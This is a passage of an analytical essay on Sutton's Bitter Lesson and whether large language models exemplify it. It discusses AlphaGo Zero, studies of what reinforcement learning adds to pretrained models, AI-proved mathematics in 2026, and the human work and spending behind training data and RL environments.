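Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with three players that had learned from human games:

| Opponent | How it learned | Result for AlphaGo Zero | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
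| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Won 100–0 | Opponent had an older network design and hand-designed features |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Human games, then the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero | Won 89–11 | Opponent had hand-designed features |
| A network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's | Human games only | Stronger within 24 hours of training | Opponent had no self-play |

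AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is the most famous result but the weakest evidence about the effect of human data. When the team tested network designs separately on the same games, two changes each added about 600 rating points. On that scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage could therefore have come from its better network.

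The third comparison supports Sutton's claim that predicting people is different from acting well. The human-trained network chose the expert's move in 60.4 per cent of test positions, a record at the time. It was better than the self-taught network at predicting both human moves and the winners of professional games, yet it played worse. But it learned only by imitation, while LLM developers add RL after imitation.

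AlphaGo Master is closer to an LLM because it began with human games and then improved through RL. Its heavy defeat is the paper's best evidence that starting from human data creates a lasting disadvantage. But Master also used hand-designed features, so its designers' knowledge may have contributed to the defeat as well as the knowledge in the data. Master's 60–0 record also supports Patel's argument that human data did not stop AlphaGo from becoming superhuman. He thinks such data stops helping much once there is enough computation, not that it does harm.

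In May 2026 the RL researcher Rishabh Agarwal objected that the fault lay in imitating human data, not in using it. A game record contains the result as well as the moves, so a program could in principle learn which positions tend to lead to wins without copying the players. None of the three opponents used human games only in this way, so the matches do not show whether Agarwal is right.

Karpathy doubts that Go is a useful precedent. He considers it a simple, closed environment and "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". Its rules serve as a perfect simulator, and every game has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce a win and a loss to learn from. A network that writes random text gets no such signal. Self-play can therefore start from nothing in Go, but this does not carry over to proofs, programs or office work.

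### What RL adds to a pretrained model

The nearest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero among LLMs is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, skipping the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. The model had still learned from human text during pretraining, so R1-Zero tests whether a model needs demonstrations before RL, but not whether it needs human data.

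*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what RL of this kind adds by comparing models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. It scored them on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures how many it can solve at all.

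In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, a separate set of 500:

| RL training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
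| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL made the model far more reliable but did not widen the range of problems it could solve, and longer training narrowed that range. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the pretrained model could solve 23 given many attempts. A version with RL solved 19, all among those 23. The pretrained model's correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to the hardest of these problems and found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

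Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model", the model before RL. Their evidence supports "originate from" better than "bounded by". On the similar problems, models trained with six different RL algorithms had pass@256 scores from 67.0 to 69.7, against 69.1 for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. The runs were short and the models small by the standards of the leading companies, and the researchers left open whether much more RL would change the result.

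Their explanation partly supports both sides. Language offers far more possible actions than Go, so without pretraining a model would almost never earn a reward. But pretraining also determines what the model tries. Answers unlike those it usually gives are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so RL keeps steering it back to its usual answers. Yue and colleagues call the pretrained knowledge a "double-edged sword" for this reason. They suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment, which is close to what Sutton recommends.

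One of their results is awkward for Sutton. Another 7-billion-weight model learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and then solved more problems than its pretrained version, however many attempts each was allowed. In this case imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve, which RL had not done. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through extensive RL, so the model imitating it may have been copying what R1 had learned by trial and error.

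Cai and colleagues obtained a contrary result in June 2026 by combining the two methods. For each of five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they first looked for problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all in 256. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems of each kind, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then ran ordinary RL. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

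So RL can take a model beyond its original range, but here it needed up to 60 demonstrations. This fits Patel's view that imitation and RL complement each other. Sutton could reply that the method works only where a teacher already knows the solution. Cai and colleagues also cite studies that found gains from RL alone, either with longer training or with scores that account for the quality of the reasoning, so their result does not show that a teacher is always necessary.

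Evidence from larger models is less controlled. In 2026, while still training a model, OpenAI tested it on First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics. At first the model could solve two of them, and by OpenAI's estimate it later solved at least three more. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy. OpenAI did not report how many problems the model could have solved before this training if given hundreds of attempts, so the result cannot be compared directly with that of Yue and colleagues.

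### Mathematics that nobody knew

In 2026 AI systems proved things no person had known, which bears directly on whether starting from human text limits a system. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades most experts had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

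OpenAI has published only a general description of the model behind the May result. It says the model is a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics and not placed inside a system for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as an LLM trained for general reasoning. OpenAI's olympiad team took a similar approach in 2025. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose RL on tasks that are hard to verify, and no formal proof tools.

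A system that starts from human text can therefore go beyond what people know, at least in mathematics. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that human data imposes a limit. It doesn't show whether a system without human text would do even better, since nobody has built one that proves theorems at this level. It also doesn't show how much of the new mathematics came from RL and how much came from combining ideas already in the text.

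Sutton's distinction between mathematics, whose rules are known, and the physical world also limits what we can conclude from these proofs. He called mathematics "more like standard planning" in the interview with Patel, a year before the Unique Games proof, so he did not invent the distinction to explain that proof away.

The same reasoning weakens Sutton's own precedent, Go, because its rules are also given. If Karpathy is right that Go is too closed to predict how AI will learn in the real world, then mathematical proofs are also weak evidence about it, although judging a proof is harder than scoring a game. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that an answer may be mostly correct but still contain errors. Karpathy's web agents are closer to the setting Sutton cares about, and the versions built on LLMs succeeded where his early attempt from scratch had failed.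 But that attempt used the learning methods of its time, and Sutton is betting on algorithms that researchers have yet to develop.

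## What should "general methods that leverage computation" mean?

Much of the dispute is about wording. Both sides accept that LLMs improve with computation, that they learn from text people wrote, and that some of them have proved new theorems. Whether this makes them a case of the Bitter Lesson depends on what Sutton's phrase "general methods that leverage computation" means. At least four readings are in use:

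1. Scale is all you need. More computation and data are enough, and new ideas add little.
2. The method scales without redesign. Its results keep improving as developers add computation, and nobody has to rebuild it along the way.
3. The method contains little designers' knowledge. Researchers put little of what they know about the task into its structure or rules.
4. The method creates its own knowledge. It finds things out through search or experience and does not depend on knowledge in the data, which is what other people put into the texts, labels or demonstrations.

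Hardly anyone defends the claim that scale is all you need. Rogers (2026) calls it the "hard" reading in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay for the machine learning conference ICLR, and doubts that many language researchers hold it. Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" comes close, but his list of what matters also includes data quality and the choice of objective. Sutton himself rejects the hard reading. He told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", but that they must scale with computation.

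According to Karpathy, researchers in the big laboratories use "bitter lesson pilled" to mean roughly that a method scales without redesign. Sutton's 2019 essay gives this reading some support, since it praises methods that "continue to scale with increased computation". Sutton also agreed when Patel suggested a similar reading to him, that tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation.

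The essay's historical examples are mostly about designers' knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the essay owed at least as much to his experience of symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote rules and symbols by hand, as to anything happening in 2019. Rogers's "soft" reading similarly holds that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The idea that a method should create its own knowledge comes from the essay's ending, where Sutton asks for agents that can discover things for themselves.

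### Whose knowledge?

Rogers, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, asks whose knowledge the soft reading rules out. Sutton criticises researchers who build in their own knowledge of a domain but leaves out the people who wrote the training text. She calls this a "giant loophole". A developer could delete every grammar rule from a translation program, train it on billions of sentences written by people who know grammar, and still say it uses no human knowledge.

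Rogers blames the comparison with chess and Go, where a program can generate its own data, choose which positions to learn from, and rely on information of uniform quality. By contrast, people have to write text before a model can learn from it, developers can only use what exists, and the quality of a text depends on what its writer stood to gain. She concludes that scaling has increased the dependence on handcrafted knowledge, and she considers this dependence unavoidable for a system that models what people know.

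The loophole is real, but Sutton's practical objections to built-in knowledge apply only weakly to text that people wrote for other purposes. He objected that building in knowledge takes researchers' time, commits them to one approach and complicates the system. Researchers don't have to write this text, because it already exists, and the training objective is the same simple one whatever the text is about. The objections apply much more strongly to data that developers commission for particular skills.

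### Applying the readings

Deep Blue, the essay's first success story, contained a great deal of designers' knowledge. It judged positions by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file. In *Deep Blue* (2001), its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu write that they created or tuned "the large majority" of the features and weights by hand. Automated tools helped in two instances, once by looking for features whose exact weight hardly mattered and once by showing that the team had given too little weight to pawns sheltering the king. Grandmasters also compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games nudged the program towards moves that experts favoured.

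Between losing to Kasparov in 1996 and beating him in 1997, Deep Blue went from 216 chess chips to 480 faster ones, and from about 6,400 evaluation features to more than 8,000. Because computation and knowledge both grew, the match results alone don't establish which mattered more. But Campbell and colleagues report that they considered the search good enough after 1996 and spent "the vast majority" of their time between the matches on the evaluation function. One of its rules, which gave a rook partial credit for a file that a friendly pawn might soon open, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

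Deep Blue does better on scaling, because more chips let it examine more positions with the same evaluation function. Some of the extra capacity was wasted, though. In tests, 24 chips were about 7 times as fast as one in positions with long forced sequences, and 18 times as fast in quiet ones.

The table applies three of the readings to Deep Blue and four other kinds of system. It leaves out "scale is all you need" because that reading is a claim about what progress requires, not a property of a method.

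| System | Scales without redesign? | Little designers' knowledge? | Creates its own knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Largely | No, experts set most of about 8,000 features by hand | No, search found the moves but people supplied the standards for judging them |
| Speech and image recognition trained on human-labelled data | Yes, if the labelled data grow too | Mostly, though some structure such as convolution remained | No, people wrote the transcripts and labels |
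| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Mostly, it had the rules and a network suited to a board | Yes, through self-play |
| LLM pretraining | Yes, with smaller gains once text runs short | Mostly, though developers choose the data | No, people wrote most of the text |
| RL with verifiable rewards | Yes, while there are enough suitable tasks | Partly, the algorithm is general but people design many tasks and checkers | Partly, the model learns from its own attempts but starts from human text |

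LLM pretraining gets almost the same answers to these questions as speech and image recognition, which the essay counts as successes. Anyone who accepts those two cases has little reason to exclude LLMs. Requiring a method to create its own knowledge would also exclude Deep Blue, speech recognition and computer vision, leaving only Go among the essay's examples.

Sutton can fairly reply that the lesson compares successive methods. In 2019 he wrote only that deep learning relies "even less" on human knowledge than the statistical methods before it. Hidden Markov models beat hand-written speech rules and later lost to deep learning. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a hand-made evaluation function, and AlphaZero later learned its own. LLMs can likewise beat hand-built language systems and then lose to whatever comes next, as Sutton told Patel he expects.

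This makes his position consistent, but it requires a way to tell which of two methods uses less human knowledge. That is easy for Deep Blue and AlphaZero, because AlphaZero used neither the hand-set features nor the grandmasters' games. It is harder for LLMs, which have much less knowledge built in by their designers than earlier language systems did but take in far more from their data. Whether they are a step toward what the lesson recommends depends on which kind of knowledge one counts.

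### From the 2019 essay to 26 words

In 2019 Sutton contrasted computation with researchers' "human knowledge of the domain". By September 2025 he was contrasting systems that get their data from people with systems that get it from experience. In May 2026 he posted a 26-word version of the lesson, in which he used the phrase "methods for creating knowledge".

Sutton paraphrased that version for Sequoia Capital, saying that AI researchers should not let human knowledge distract them, as it often has, and should focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. When one of the interviewers, Alfred Lin, suggested "rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed it to "rather than scaling with human input". The correction is useful because an agent that learns from experience also needs a great deal of data. Sutton objects to needing people to supply it.

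"Human input" covers labels and training text as well as rules, so the new wording closes Rogers's loophole. The change is mostly one of emphasis, since Sutton's current position follows the essay's last paragraph, which called for agents that discover. But in the same essay he listed "learning on huge training sets" among the strengths of deep learning in speech recognition, without objecting that people had transcribed the recordings. Readers who took LLMs as an instance of the lesson were following the essay's examples.

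Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied that current AI systems depend on human knowledge, even in their prompts and tools. Sutton could accept most of this, since he makes a similar complaint about LLMs. But Marcus has long argued for building more structured knowledge into AI, while Sutton wants less. Prompts and tools are easier to remove than training text; OpenAI's o3, for example, worked without the contest strategy its predecessor used.

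### Does the human work only move elsewhere?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more general objection in *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay. He argues that learning systems still need human ingenuity and only move it elsewhere. His example is an image classifier that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. Engineers could build that ability in. If they instead collect and label enough images to teach it, Brooks says, they are building in just as much knowledge. He calls it "sleight of hand" not to count this work or the work of designing the network and its training.

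Brooks was right about labels, but his point about networks is less true now. He wrote that most problems needed a person to design a specific network, whereas developers now use the same basic design, the transformer, for text, code and images. He also thought it would be extravagant to make a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, an assumption that convolution builds in. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer without that built-in assumption, which reduced the knowledge designers had to supply but not the need for labels. With enough labelled images, it matched the best convolutional networks.

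Brooks also treats all ingenuity the same, although some of it is reusable. A better learning algorithm helps across tasks, while a colour correction stage helps only with vision. Sutton wants researchers to work on learning algorithms. Brooks's objection is therefore strong against the claim that scale is all you need, but weaker against the claim that researchers should avoid building in knowledge of particular tasks.

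### How much human work current training needs

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described the kind of shift Brooks had in mind. He said that nobody had to think hard about which data to use in pretraining, because they used all of it, but that in RL somebody has to decide what to train on. He had heard that all the companies have teams producing new RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets with a way of scoring the result. He suspected that these teams take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests they want the next model to look good on.

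Sutskever thinks the models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. This resemblance could explain why models did so well on tests while making elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

His contrast makes pretraining sound less selective than it is. Rogers describes a trend of "data ablations", in which developers test different training mixtures and keep those that do best on chosen benchmarks. She sees this as an update of the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, with developers now sampling hundreds of examples of each pattern. The method works for common patterns but leaves rare ones uncovered, and developers do not know which ones are missing.

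Rogers also cites FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems to which OpenAI had exclusive access when it reported its results. She takes this access as a sign that even a leading company sees task-specific human knowledge as the best strategy. This is weak evidence, because access to the problems doesn't show that OpenAI needed them. She notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without access, though she distrusts such reports about closed systems.

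Patel drew a broader conclusion in December 2025. He described a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or to make financial models in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He also quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who calls the practice "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems were programs, popular in the 1980s, that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. In Millidge's comparison, specialists now write worked examples, and the model learns to imitate them.

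Patel considers two replies. One is that developers need these skills only to build an AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem, and he points out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. The other reply is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools. But most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one workplace, such as how a laboratory prepares its microscope slides, and a separate training programme for each case would cost too much.

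His dilemma leaves out an intermediate possibility, that training on many purpose-built tasks produces abilities that carry over to other tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence for this, since OpenAI describes the model behind its May result as general-purpose. They are weaker evidence about office work. Companies that compete for customers also have a reason to buy whatever improves the next release, so their spending is a poor guide to how soon they expect models to learn on the job.

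The spending is considerable:

- Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.
- More than 35 companies sell such environments, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.
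- Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays this figure from The Information and adds that about 91 per cent came from developers of foundation models, the large general models behind AI products.
- Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for this kind of work in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).
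- The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million in six months. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody, whose company sells human expertise, wrote that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it", which is nearly the opposite of the Bitter Lesson.

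These figures show that human work is still valuable, but Sutton never denied that human knowledge helps in the short term. For his argument it matters more whether the work has to grow along with computation. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that the two go together, and gives this estimate for a single task:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

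If developers use the task in five runs, the computation costs $2,400. A badly designed task wastes that money, so Mechanize concludes that developers should spend heavily on good ones. Mechanize sells RL tasks, but the reasoning is sound for a developer who has to buy them. It also means that added computation makes human work more valuable, at least for now. RL with verifiable rewards will scale only as fast as people can supply good tasks, unless models learn to set and check useful tasks themselves.

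Learning from real use would also reduce the need for purpose-built tasks, but Rogers points out that a company that trained its customer service chatbot on live conversations would make its customers bear the consequences of the chatbot's mistakes. Sutton's alternative needs less human input during development, but it may place a greater burden on the people who deal with the system afterwards.

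### What kind of claim the lesson is

The Bitter Lesson makes a historical generalisation, proposes a cause and offers some advice. The proposed cause is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers' time does not. Brooks questioned this in 2019, arguing that progress in chips was slowing. If the price of computation stopped falling, the generalisation would still be true of the past, but there would be less reason to expect the pattern to continue.

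Sutton said that the lesson need not hold for the next 70 years when Patel asked about another way the reason behind it could stop applying. Patel asked him to imagine millions of AI researchers whose numbers grow with the available computation. It might then make sense to have them design a special solution for every task. Sutton first asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise, and then said of the lesson, "who cares about that?" The example matters because the lesson contrasts computation with scarce human expertise. If computers could produce the expertise too, a system full of specialised knowledge might itself be a product of general methods.

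Such a generalisation can justify a bet, but it can't settle whether LLMs will be overtaken. The comparative version is very hard to refute because it has no deadline. However well LLMs perform, a supporter can say that the method that will overtake them has not arrived yet. Sutton's forecast that systems learning from experience will do better can be tested only once someone specifies the tasks, the budget and the date.
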